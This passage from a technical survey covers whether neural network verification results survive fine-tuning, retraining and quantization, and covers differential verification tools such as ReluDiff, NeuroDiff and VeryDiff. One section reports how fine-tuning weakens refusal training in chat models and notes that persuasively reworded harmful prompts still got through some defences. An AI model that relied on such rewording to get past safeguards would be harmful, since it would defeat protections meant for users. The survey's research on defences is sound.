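If the retrained network violates the property, reusing earlier verification results cannot restore the guarantee. The input x = 1 is a counterexample here, since h1 is 1.1 and the output is 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76. In a large network, someone first has to find such an input.

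The network in the middle row has the original weights, but fine-tuning has raised both hidden biases from 0 to 0.3. On the right half of the input range, h1 reaches 1.3 and h2 reaches 0.3, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.6. The two neurons never reach these maximums at the same input, because h2 is 0.3 only at x = 0, where h1 is also 0.3. The property still holds, but to prove it the verifier has to split again at −0.5 and 0.5, which lowers the bound to 1.3.

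Cheng and Yan give a similar example in which the input set grows but the weights stay the same. The old proof stored an upper bound of 12 for one inner neuron. After the two input ranges grew from [−1, 1] to [−1, 1.1], the same interval calculation gave 12.4, so the stored bound appeared to fail. An exact calculation showed that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the stored bound still held. Stored bounds can be so loose that a new estimate above them is only weak evidence that they have failed.

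In the bottom row, the old split still works. The upper bound is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 on the left half and 1.1 on the right half, which leaves a margin of 0.4. The verifier needs two bounding calls instead of the original three because it can skip the attempt on the whole range. Cheng and Yan also describe a stricter test, which keeps the old inner-layer regions and checks that each updated layer maps one region into the next. This network would fail that test if the stored range for h1 were [0, 1], since h1 now reaches 1.1.

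### Neurons that switch between active and inactive

The biases in the middle row also changed where h2 is active. In the original network, h2 was inactive for every x above 0, so the output there was x. In the updated network, h2 stays active until x reaches 0.3, so between 0 and 0.3 the output is (x + 0.3) + (−x + 0.3), a constant 0.6.

Each case in a proof about a ReLU network usually ends with a bound on a linear function. If retraining switches a neuron on or off for some of the inputs in that case, the bound is for the wrong linear function on those inputs. In a deeper network, one switch also changes the values passed to later neurons and may cause some of them to switch too.

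*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) avoids the problem by replacing the network's usual single set of weights with two, one that determines which neurons are active and one that computes the values. Editing only the value weights leaves every activation pattern unchanged, and if the edits are all in one layer, the output varies linearly with them.

Switching may be rare when the update is small. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) proves that, for almost every input, a small enough weight change leaves the activation pattern unchanged. In its experiments, patterns tended to settle earlier in training than the weights did. But the size of change that is small enough depends on the input. In the example, any increase in the two biases makes both neurons active at x = 0. Inputs near 0 need a larger increase to switch, but any fixed increase switches some of them. A verifier has to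 cover the whole region, including the inputs next to the boundary.

How many activation patterns change also depends on the kind of training. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) contrasts "lazy" training, in which neurons stay close to their starting values and most patterns never change, with a setting in which many patterns change, some of them well after the initial phase.

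### Retraining from a new random start

In the cases so far, each neuron in the updated network has had an obvious counterpart in the original, the neuron in the same position. Retraining from new random weights removes even this correspondence.

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. A hidden layer passes on the sum of aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) over its neurons j, where wⱼ and bⱼ are the neuron's incoming weights and bias, aⱼ its outgoing weights, and σ the activation function. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this sum, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of 50 neurons, as in the ACAS Xu networks, has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, and nothing in the training favours one over another. Swapping the two neurons in the original example gives h1 = ReLU(−x) and h2 = ReLU(x). The network still computes the absolute value of x, but the stored result that h1 = 0 for negative x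 no longer holds.

Neurons can also differ in scale. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, if h1 changes from ReLU(x) with an outgoing weight of 1 to ReLU(2x) with an outgoing weight of 0.5, it contributes the same amount to the output, but its range grows from [0, 1] to [0, 2]. Other equivalent weights aren't related by reordering or rescaling. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that ReLU(0x + 0) and ReLU(0x − 1) are both always zero, but neither operation turns one set of weights into the other.

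If two training runs produced the same neurons in a different order, a tool could match them up. *Convergent Learning* (2015) was an early test of how far such matching can go. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for matches among five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different random starting weights. They counted a neuron as matched if its activity across 100 million tokens of text correlated much more strongly with that of some neuron in the other copies than a randomized baseline did. Only 1% to 5% of neurons passed. The choice of threshold affects this share, and GPT-2 uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, but the share is low for models with the same architecture and training data.

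Continued training preserves more than retraining from scratch does. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 6% of neurons matched across separate runs, but more than 80% of the matched ones still had counterparts at later points in their own run. The second figure doesn't cover the unmatched neurons, which make up more than 94% of the total, so it is only partial evidence that neurons keep their roles.

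Matching whole layers at once can work better than matching single neurons, but it doesn't do so reliably. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports one training setup for VGG16, an image classifier, in which two methods both failed to find a neuron order that aligned the networks, and another setup in which one of them succeeded. Even when alignment succeeds, the matched neurons are similar but not equal, so a verifier would still have to compute every bound again.

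Retraining from scratch makes stored bounds, learned conflicts and splits on individual neurons meaningless, because they all refer to neurons by position. The property being verified still makes sense, and so does a split of the input range, such as the one at x = 0, although that split may no longer be useful.

### Why the worst case overstates the loss

The best counterargument is that worst cases are unusual. The product-of-norms bound covers changes that push every layer in the most damaging direction, but fine-tuning and quantization are not designed to do that. Ugare and colleagues observe that an original network and its updated version behave alike on most inputs, and conclude that the proofs for the two networks should also be related.

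Researchers tested how much a network can change before reusing an earlier verification search stops saving time by adding random noise to the weights of five image classifiers. With changes of 2% per weight, a verifier that reused the old search was between 1.29 and 1.97 times as fast as one that started over. With changes of 10%, reuse was slower than starting over on four of the five networks. The researchers think quantization, pruning and fine-tuning usually alter a network less than the 2% noise did, so reuse should be faster for practical updates. However, their main experiments used quantized networks, so the claim is less well supported for fine-tuning.

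After a small update, the old proof record is likely to be a good guide to the new proof, which can reduce the computation needed. But it doesn't restore the guarantee, which fails if a single input in the region violates the property. The updated network could behave like the original on most inputs and still violate the property on one. Whether it does depends on the margin as well as on the size of the update. The fine-tuned example has a maximum output of 1.1, well below the limit of 1.5. If the limit had been 1.05, the original network would still have satisfied the property, but the fine-tuned network would have violated it.

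## Does a pretrained model's robustness survive fine-tuning?

Researchers have measured how often fine-tuning makes a property false, mostly for robustness to small changes in the input. They usually start from a model pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it for a narrower task.

Robustness often falls sharply when the developer fine-tunes every layer on ordinary data, even if the model becomes very accurate on the new task. More of it survives in some settings, such as when the pretraining data mixed clean and noisy images. Even then, an old guarantee about which class the model assigns to images near a given one may not make sense for the fine-tuned model, because the new task usually has new classes.

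### Attacks and certificates

Researchers test robustness empirically by attacking the model, searching for a small change to the input that makes it answer wrongly. A common attack on images, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the model's error while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the limit can alter the answer.

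The true share of robust images lies between certified accuracy and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can be too high because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed, and certified accuracy can be too low because the verifier doesn't prove every true property.

Both figures are also averages over a test set, so certified accuracy can stay at 70% after an update even if some images lose their guarantee and others gain one.

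### Certified accuracy after fine-tuning

Very few studies measure certified robustness after fine-tuning. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) described retraining without losing verified properties as unexplored. They verified networks trained on four datasets, including ACAS Xu, and then retrained them on new data. Existing continual learning methods, which try to preserve a network's earlier abilities, often lost the verified properties. Pham and Sun's method, which limits how the weights can change, preserved all of them.

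The most detailed figures come from Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier on top of an existing one. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the existing classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the most common class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂. Then no change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

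R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.32. If fine-tuning lowers p₁ to 0.8 and raises p₂ to 0.2, R falls to about 0.21. The answer is still correct, but the image is no longer certified at a radius of 0.25.

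Qiu and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25. "Noisy" means images with noise of σ = 0.25, and "mixed" means clean images plus images at several noise levels.

| Pretraining images | Fine-tuning images | All layers trained | Only last layer trained |
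|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Noisy | Clean | 21.6% | 65.9% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Mixed | Clean | 71.4% | 67.3% |

With ten classes, 10.1% is about what guessing would achieve. The second row shows that ordinary fine-tuning can remove much of a model's robustness. After noisy pretraining and fine-tuning on clean images, the model classified 94.4% of clean test images correctly, but only 21.6% with a certificate. Freezing every layer except the last prevented most of this loss.

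Mixed pretraining prevented this loss without freezing any weights. Qiu and colleagues explain that a model pretrained only on noisy images has to change a lot to suit clean ones, while a model that has already seen both needs only minor adjustments. The result also depended on the type of normalization. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales inner values using averages over a group of images, and those averages shift when the noisy images are removed from training. Certified accuracy was 12.3% with batch normalization and 71.4% with layer normalization, which rescales each image separately. Ordinary accuracy was about 98% in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the loss.

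Qiu and colleagues computed all these certificates from scratch on the fine-tuned models, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepting a 0.1% chance that any given radius was too large. They started from pretrained weights that were easier to certify, but reused no part of an earlier proof. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the underlying network's answer to a single image.

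### Training only the last layer

Freezing the early layers makes it possible to bound the robustness of the new classifier mathematically. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, write the model as f(x) = W g(x). The frozen layers compute g(x), a list of numbers called the representation, and the new last layer W turns it into one score per class. Let s(x) be the furthest that the representation can move when someone changes x within the allowed limit. The classifier is robust at x if, for every other class j,

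s(x) < (score of the predicted class y − score of j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

where W_y and W_j are the rows of W that compute the two scores. The proof is short:

- If the representation moves by v, the gap between the two scores changes by (W_y − W_j) · v.
- That change is at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ times the length of v, which is at most s(x).
- If this product is smaller than the original gap, class y stays ahead.

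For example, suppose g(x) = (3, 1), and the rows for classes A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 3 and 1, so the gap is 2, and the distance between the two rows is √2. The prediction is safe as long as the representation moves by less than 2/√2, or about 1.41. Suppose a developer then trains a different last layer, in which B's row is (0.5, 1). B's score rises to 2.5, and the safe distance falls to about 0.45. If s(x) is 1, the condition holds for the first layer but not for the second, although the frozen layers are the same. A robust representation therefore helps only if the new layer separates the classes widely enough.

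This condition would allow a proof to be reused. A verifier could prove an upper bound on s(x) once, and checking each new last layer on that input would then take only simple arithmetic. Nern and colleagues point out that results from before fine-tuning could yield guarantees afterwards, but in their experiments they estimated s(x) with attacks. An attack finds a large movement of the representation, not necessarily the largest, so their figures are not proven bounds. Bound propagation would give a guaranteed upper bound, though a looser one.

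Their other theorem concerns the average loss, a measure of the model's error:

loss under attack − ordinary loss ≤ L(W) × C₁ × average s(x) + C₂ × √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n)

L(W) measures the size of the last layer's weights. The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and C₂ and changes by at most C₁ times any change in the scores. The average must also be over n independently drawn images not used in training. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − ρ. Its final term allows for sampling error and disappears if the bound only needs to cover those n images. For the usual classification loss, C₁ is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest row of W.

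Nern and colleagues tested both results on adversarially trained models, whose training images included attacked ones. They took a model pretrained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and trained a new last layer for CIFAR-10. Here L(W) was 4.4 and the average s(x) was 0.98, so the bound on the rise in loss under attack was about 8.6. The measured rise was 0.74. The condition for individual images was also conservative. Of the test images, 42.2% withstood the attack, but only 13.4% met the condition. Every image that met it withstood the attack.

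A developer can also use the average s(x) as a warning before any fine-tuning, because computing it requires no labels. For a model pretrained on ImageNet, the average was 1.27 on ImageNet images, 2.75 on Intel Image (a set of scene photographs), 15.7 on CIFAR-10, and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures). The CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images are very small, and the researchers had to enlarge them. As the next table shows, last-layer training preserved robustness on Intel Image but preserved little or none on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

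| Pretraining data | New task | Robust accuracy, last layer trained | Robust accuracy, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 56.8% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 85.3% | 85.8% |

Freezing the pretrained layers is not always safer than full fine-tuning. It worked much better after pretraining on CIFAR-100, but after pretraining on ImageNet it did worse on two tasks and about equally well on the third. If the frozen layers react strongly to small changes in the new images, training only the last layer cannot correct this, but full fine-tuning can. The theorems do not cover full fine-tuning, because it changes g.

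Neither theorem explains why adversarial training produces robust representations. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for two-layer networks. It assumes that each input is a mix of a few features out of many possible ones. In ordinary training, a hidden neuron may respond to several features, so an attacker can influence it through features that are absent from the input. Adversarial training pushes each neuron towards responding to one or a few features, which removes most of these ways to attack it.

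Xing and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier on CIFAR-10. After adversarial pretraining and a new last layer trained on clean images, robust accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 49.5% for the adversarially trained network itself. With ordinary pretraining instead, it was 0.1%. The pretraining and the new task used the same dataset, which is the easiest case for transfer.

### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

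Other early studies examined ordinary fine-tuning. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that image classifiers made robust for ImageNet did not stay robust after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) compared ten pairs of text classifiers shared on Hugging Face, each consisting of a classifier and a fine-tuned version of it. They tested the models with six attacks that alter characters, words or phrasing. In all eight pairs built on BERT, the attacks succeeded more often on the fine-tuned model. The paper gives the average increase as 12.60 percentage points in one place and 16.84 in another. In the two pairs built on Electra, the attacks succeeded less often on the fine-tuned model.

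Two pairs are too few to show that Electra is the reason. Three of the BERT pairs also start from the same financial model, and the attacked texts were reviews, unlike the material that several of the models were made for. More usefully, of the texts that yielded a successful attack on the original model, 71.3% or 78.57% (the paper again gives both figures) also yielded one on the fine-tuned model. The attack success rate on ordinary test texts was 58.24%, so a developer could sensibly test the old model's known failures first.

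These comparisons cover only the start and end of fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) also measured robustness during it. They fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods on six datasets, all from the same vision transformer, an image model pretrained on 14 million photographs. On five datasets, they attacked the models with PGD every 50 training steps at first and less often later. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, a very small amount. On the sixth dataset, they tested a different kind of robustness, accuracy on images in an unfamiliar style.

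Robustness to attack rose and then fell during fine-tuning. On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects in 256 classes, four of the methods reached about 90% ordinary accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end of training. Li and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to use features from pretraining, then gains its last few points of ordinary accuracy from patterns that predict the class well but that an attacker can easily disturb.

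To compare methods, they plotted each model's accuracy against its robustness at every stage. They kept the points that no other point beat on both measures and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
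| BitFit | Bias terms only | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | Small added modules with compressed weights | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | Factors that rescale inner values | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | Compact changes to attention layers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | Small added modules | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
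| Linear probing | Last layer only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

For harder tasks, Li and colleagues recommend methods that adapt the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an image. Their results support BitFit at least as well, since it comes first or second on all five datasets and Compacter beats it by only 0.01 on each of the three harder ones. The area also includes models from early in training, so a developer who trains to the end may not get the compromise that a large area suggests.

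Last-layer training did poorly here, although it preserved robustness well in some of the earlier experiments. But the starting models differ, and this vision transformer had only ordinary pretraining, so its frozen layers had no trained-in robustness to preserve. Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained models to future work.

Full fine-tuning was the most accurate method on unfamiliar styles, at about 73%, and last-layer training was the least accurate, at about 61%. This kind of robustness followed ordinary accuracy and did not fall after an early peak. A developer who needs both kinds of robustness has to test for each separately.

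### Safety training in language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they want the models to keep refusing after customers fine-tune them. This goal is similar to a property such as "for every harmful request, the model refuses", but nobody has defined the set of harmful requests precisely enough for a verifier to check it. Researchers instead send test prompts and count how often the model fails to refuse. A single failure disproves the property, but a model that refuses every test prompt may still comply with other harmful requests.

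In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters to see whether a developer could prevent this by finding and protecting the part of the weights responsible for safety.

For each model, the researchers subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights afterwards and identified the main directions of the difference. These directions mattered for both useful skills and harmful behaviour, whereas directions that encoded safety alone should matter much more for harmful behaviour. The researchers took the part of each fine-tuning update that lay along these directions and compared it with random parts of the same size. It improved mathematics more when the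 update came from mathematics problems, and it produced more harmful behaviour when the update came from harmful examples.

They then did the reverse and removed these directions from an update that mixed useful and harmful training. This training had raised one Qwen model's mathematics accuracy from 74% to 81%, and its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the models, removing the directions lowered accuracy and harmfulness together. It reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did, but didn't reduce harmfulness any faster.

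The models' activations on harmful and harmless prompts did not separate either. Activations for two sets of harmful prompts were sometimes less similar to each other than to those for mathematics problems. These experiments rule out only linear separation, in which safety has its own set of directions, but many proposed defences rely on it.

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) try to concentrate safety in fewer numbers by representing the weights differently. Suppose a layer has two weights, 3 and 1, and refusals depend on their sum. Freezing the first weight does not protect the sum, because fine-tuning can still change the second. If the layer instead stores the sum and the difference, the sum can be frozen while fine-tuning changes the difference.

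Their method, WSR-Tune, does this for the large weight matrices in each layer:

- It records the inputs that reach the layer while the model processes harmful prompts paired with refusals.
- It finds the main directions of those inputs and rewrites the weights in terms of them.
- It estimates how strongly each rewritten weight affects the refusals and freezes the top 10%.
- It fine-tunes the rest on the new task.

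Kim and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on mathematics problems and then tested them with harmful prompts, both unchanged and reworded by three automated methods. The table gives the average share of prompts that the model did not refuse and its accuracy on the mathematics task.

| Model | Not refused, ordinary fine-tuning | Not refused, WSR-Tune | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, WSR-Tune |
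|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.78% | 6.90% | 41.17% | 38.99% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.04% | 1.35% | 45.94% | 49.58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.65% | 6.40% | 21.52% | 22.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.28% | 5.62% | 12.12% | 13.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.62% | 2.68% | 67.32% | 70.81% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.37% | 4.99% | 69.75% | 70.81% |

WSR-Tune produced more refusals than ordinary fine-tuning on all six models and better mathematics results on five. The improvement was large for the two Llama-2 models and small for some of the others. The table does not include scores from before fine-tuning, so it does not show how much of its original safety each model kept. The averages also combine tests with different results. For example, the Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned with WSR-Tune refused every unaltered prompt but failed to refuse 18% of the prompts that one method had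 reworded to be persuasive.

Freezing weights gave most of the benefit on that model. When Kim and colleagues froze the most important weights without rewriting them first, the share of prompts the model didn't refuse fell from 20.78% to 9.17%. Rewriting the weights before freezing them lowered it further, to 6.90%, but also lowered mathematics accuracy by 1.4 points. This fits the finding that safety doesn't occupy a separate part of the weights. On new test examples, the frozen part of the rewritten weights covered 53% of the signal from safety examples, but also 36% of the signal from mathematics problems. Without rewriting, the frozen part covered 32% and 29%.

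The researchers also tested SN-Tune, an earlier defence that freezes neurons thought to be important for safety. On all six models, it left more prompts unrefused than ordinary fine-tuning did. On Llama-3.1-8B, 54.35% of prompts were unrefused with SN-Tune, compared with 9.28% with ordinary fine-tuning.

WSR-Tune guarantees that the frozen weights do not change, so their contribution to a layer's output stays the same if the layer receives the same input. But fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, so the input usually changes, and the unfrozen weights' contribution can change freely. The guarantee therefore covers only the frozen weights, and the evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests comes entirely from the test prompts.

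## Can the verifier check only the difference between the old and new networks?

The verifier can check only the difference if the update is small and the original network satisfied the property with some margin. This is the closest counterpart of regression verification, but the verifier proves that the two networks' outputs stay close rather than that they are equal. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) calls this differential verification, a name already used for programs.

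### Two definitions of equivalence

Let f be the original network and f′ the updated one. They are ε-equivalent on an input region if every output differs by less than ε at every input x in the region:

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε

Two networks are top-1 equivalent if they assign the same class to every input in the region. This neither implies nor follows from having close outputs. If the two highest scores at some input are 2.1 and 2.0, changing each by only 0.06 can reverse their order and change the class. Doubling every score changes the outputs a lot but never changes the class.

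In the worst case, ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence are both as hard to prove as an ordinary property of a single network. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) showed this for ε-equivalence in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, and Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) showed it for top-1 equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. Any reduction in work therefore has to come from the similarity between the two networks.

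### How a margin carries a guarantee over

Suppose the property says that some weighted sum of the outputs, c·f(x), stays at or below a limit b on the region. The old proof established it with margin m, so c·f(x) ≤ b − m. If the update raises this sum by less than m everywhere on the region, the updated network satisfies the property too:

c·f′(x) = c·f(x) + c·(f′(x) − f(x)) < (b − m) + m = b

The old proof already bounds the first term, so the verifier only has to bound the second. Only increases matter here, because an update that lowers the sum makes the property easier to satisfy.

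Local robustness depends on the margin between the correct class's score and each other score. If the old proof shows that this margin is always at least 3, the class cannot change as long as every score moves by less than 1.5. In general, ε-equivalence with ε equal to half the margin is enough, because the correct score could fall by up to ε while another rises by up to ε.

### Tracking the difference through the layers

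Computing an output range for each network and subtracting is the obvious way to bound the difference, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the running example, the original network is h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), o = h1 + h2, and the updated one is h1 = ReLU(1.1x), h2 = ReLU(−0.9x), o = h1 + 1.2 h2. On [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for the original output and [0, 2.18] for the updated one. Subtracting the original's lower bound from the updated network's upper bound gives a maximum increase of 2.18, far above the margin of 0.5.

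This bound is so loose because it pairs outputs from different inputs. Even for two copies of the original network, subtracting ranges gives [−2, 2], although the true difference is always zero. Paulsen and colleagues tried a version of this test on existing verifiers by joining two identical copies of a network into one larger network that output their difference. DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, could not prove that the difference was near zero, and ReluVal, which splits the input region, timed out after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

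ReluDiff pairs each neuron with the neuron in the same position in the other network. For each pair it computes the range of the old value h, the range of the new value h′, and a separate range for h′ − h. The difference starts at exactly 0, because both networks receive the same input. A connection whose weight changes from w to w′ then contributes

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h

The first term is the difference carried over from earlier layers, and the second is the difference that the weight change adds. The equation also holds with the two networks' roles exchanged, as w(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h′, and Teuber and colleagues use this form in their 2024 tool. If the developer froze the early layers, the difference stays at 0 until the first changed layer. The frozen layers then serve much the same purpose as the shared functions that Godlin and Strichman replace with a single symbol.

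ReLU is harder to handle because each neuron in a pair can be active, inactive or unstable, which makes nine combinations. The difference passes through unchanged if both neurons are active and becomes 0 if both are inactive. If both are unstable, the verifier can use the fact that ReLU never moves two numbers further apart.

In the running example, using the exchanged form of the equation, the calculation is:

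- The inputs to h1 in the two networks are x and 1.1x, which differ by 0.1x. The inputs to h2 are −x and −0.9x, which also differ by 0.1x. Both differences lie in [−0.1, 0.1].
- After ReLU, both differences still lie in [−0.1, 0.1].
- At the output, h1 contributes at most 0.1. The inherited difference in h2 contributes at most 0.1, and the change in its outgoing weight contributes at most 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
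- The total is at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.38.

Since 0.38 is below 0.5, the updated network satisfies the property, and its output is at most 1 + 0.38 = 1.38. The verifier did not split the input range, although it had to when proving the property for the original network. ReluDiff's own form of the equation gives 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.2 = 0.42, which is also below 0.5. The product-of-norms formula narrowly failed, giving 0.511 for the same update, because it ignores the range of values that h2 can take.

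### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

When the bound is too loose, ReluDiff halves the range of one input and repeats the analysis on each half. It chooses the input whose influence on the output differs most between the two networks, after allowing for the width of its range. In one small example, a tool for single networks would have split x₁, which affects the output most, but ReluDiff splits x₂ because its effect differs more between the two networks.

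Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks: the 45 ACAS Xu networks, three classifiers of handwritten digits and one that recognises human activities from phone sensors. The largest had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They made each updated network by cutting the original's weights from 32 bits to 16. With a limit of 30 minutes per property, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 equivalence properties, and neither of the other two tools proved more than 413. For one ACAS Xu input region, ReluDiff examined about 66,000 subregions across 42 networks, while ReluVal examined more than 66 million. On the largest network, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 cases when every pixel could vary by three grey levels out of 255.

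ReluDiff loses accuracy at unstable neurons, where it often replaces a formula in x with a fixed range. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, describe a successor that applies linear relaxation to the difference, enclosing it between sloping planes. In the running example, the upper lines are:

- 0.05x + 0.05 for the difference in h1
- 0.05x + 0.05 for the difference in h2
- −0.45x + 0.45 for the new value of h2, which the weight change multiplies by 0.2

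Their contributions sum to 0.01x + 0.19, which is at most 0.20. Sloping bounds therefore almost halve the earlier figure of 0.38, but the true maximum is 0.1.

NeuroDiff also introduces new variables for the differences at some unstable hidden neurons. If one of these differences reaches the output by two routes with opposite signs, part of its error cancels. Each extra variable slows the calculation, so the tool limits their number and favours early layers, whose errors can grow through more of the network. On the largest digit classifier, with every pixel allowed to vary by eight grey levels, an improved version of ReluDiff proved an average bound of 3.80 on the output difference in a single pass. The sloping planes alone reduced this bound to 2.39 and the new variables alone to 3.77, but together they reduced it to 1.30.

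NeuroDiff was sometimes more than a thousand times as fast as the improved ReluDiff. On the input region of the first ACAS Xu property, it proved that the scores change by less than 0.01 for 41 of 45 networks, while the improved ReluDiff proved this for 15. But Paulsen and Wang again tested only a cut in precision from 32 bits to 16, which is a much smaller change than most fine-tuning.

### Exact methods and larger weight changes

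Other methods don't need to pair neurons, so the two networks can even have different architectures. Marko Kleine Büning, Philipp Kern and Carsten Sinz proposed one in 2020 that turns both networks into a single mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A variable a, which can only be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is active, and four inequalities describe its output y:

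y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The two networks share the same input variables, and a solver looks for the input that maximises the difference between their outputs. The answer is exact, but each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of possible settings. Teuber and colleagues, who call this method MILPEquiv, report that it worked well on small cases, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 84 ReLU neurons in total.

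Geometric path enumeration passes the input region through the original network, cutting it wherever a neuron switches between active and inactive. It then sends each piece through the updated network and cuts again. On each final piece, both outputs are linear functions of the same input, so the method can compute their difference exactly. In the running example, one cut at 0 is enough. For positive x the outputs are x and 1.1x, and for negative x they are −x and −1.08x, so the increase never exceeds 0.1.

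The number of pieces can grow exponentially. When the networks are similar, paired neurons also switch at almost the same place, which leaves extremely thin pieces between the two cuts. On such a piece, one solver returned very different maximums for the same problem. Teuber and colleagues therefore recheck doubtful pieces with exact arithmetic. They also use approximate bounds for some neurons, which helped reduce the total time on nine test problems from 54,390 seconds to 1,553.

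In their experiments, ReluDiff depended heavily on the weight changes being small. Cutting ACAS Xu weights to 16 bits changed them by an average of 0.00009, and ReluDiff quickly proved the two versions equivalent. Retraining changed the weights by an average of 0.48, and ReluDiff was then much slower than path enumeration and timed out for small values of ε. Path enumeration proved equivalence to within 0.05 for the two retrained networks in 167 and 327 seconds, while MILPEquiv reached its three-hour limit on both. However, the retraining was designed to produce networks that were likely to match the originals in some regions, so networks from ordinary fine-tuning could be harder to verify.

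The 2024 tool VeryDiff returns to tracking differences. It writes each value and each difference as a constant plus multiples of variables that range over [−1, 1]. These expressions describe a shape called a zonotope. The two networks share the variables that represent the input, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel.

Teuber and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu networks with 5% to 30% of their neurons removed. The table covers 306 attempts to prove that the scores change by less than 0.05, each limited to two minutes.

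| Tool | Equivalence proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 3 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 35 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 87 |
| Path enumeration | 37 | 142 | 127 |
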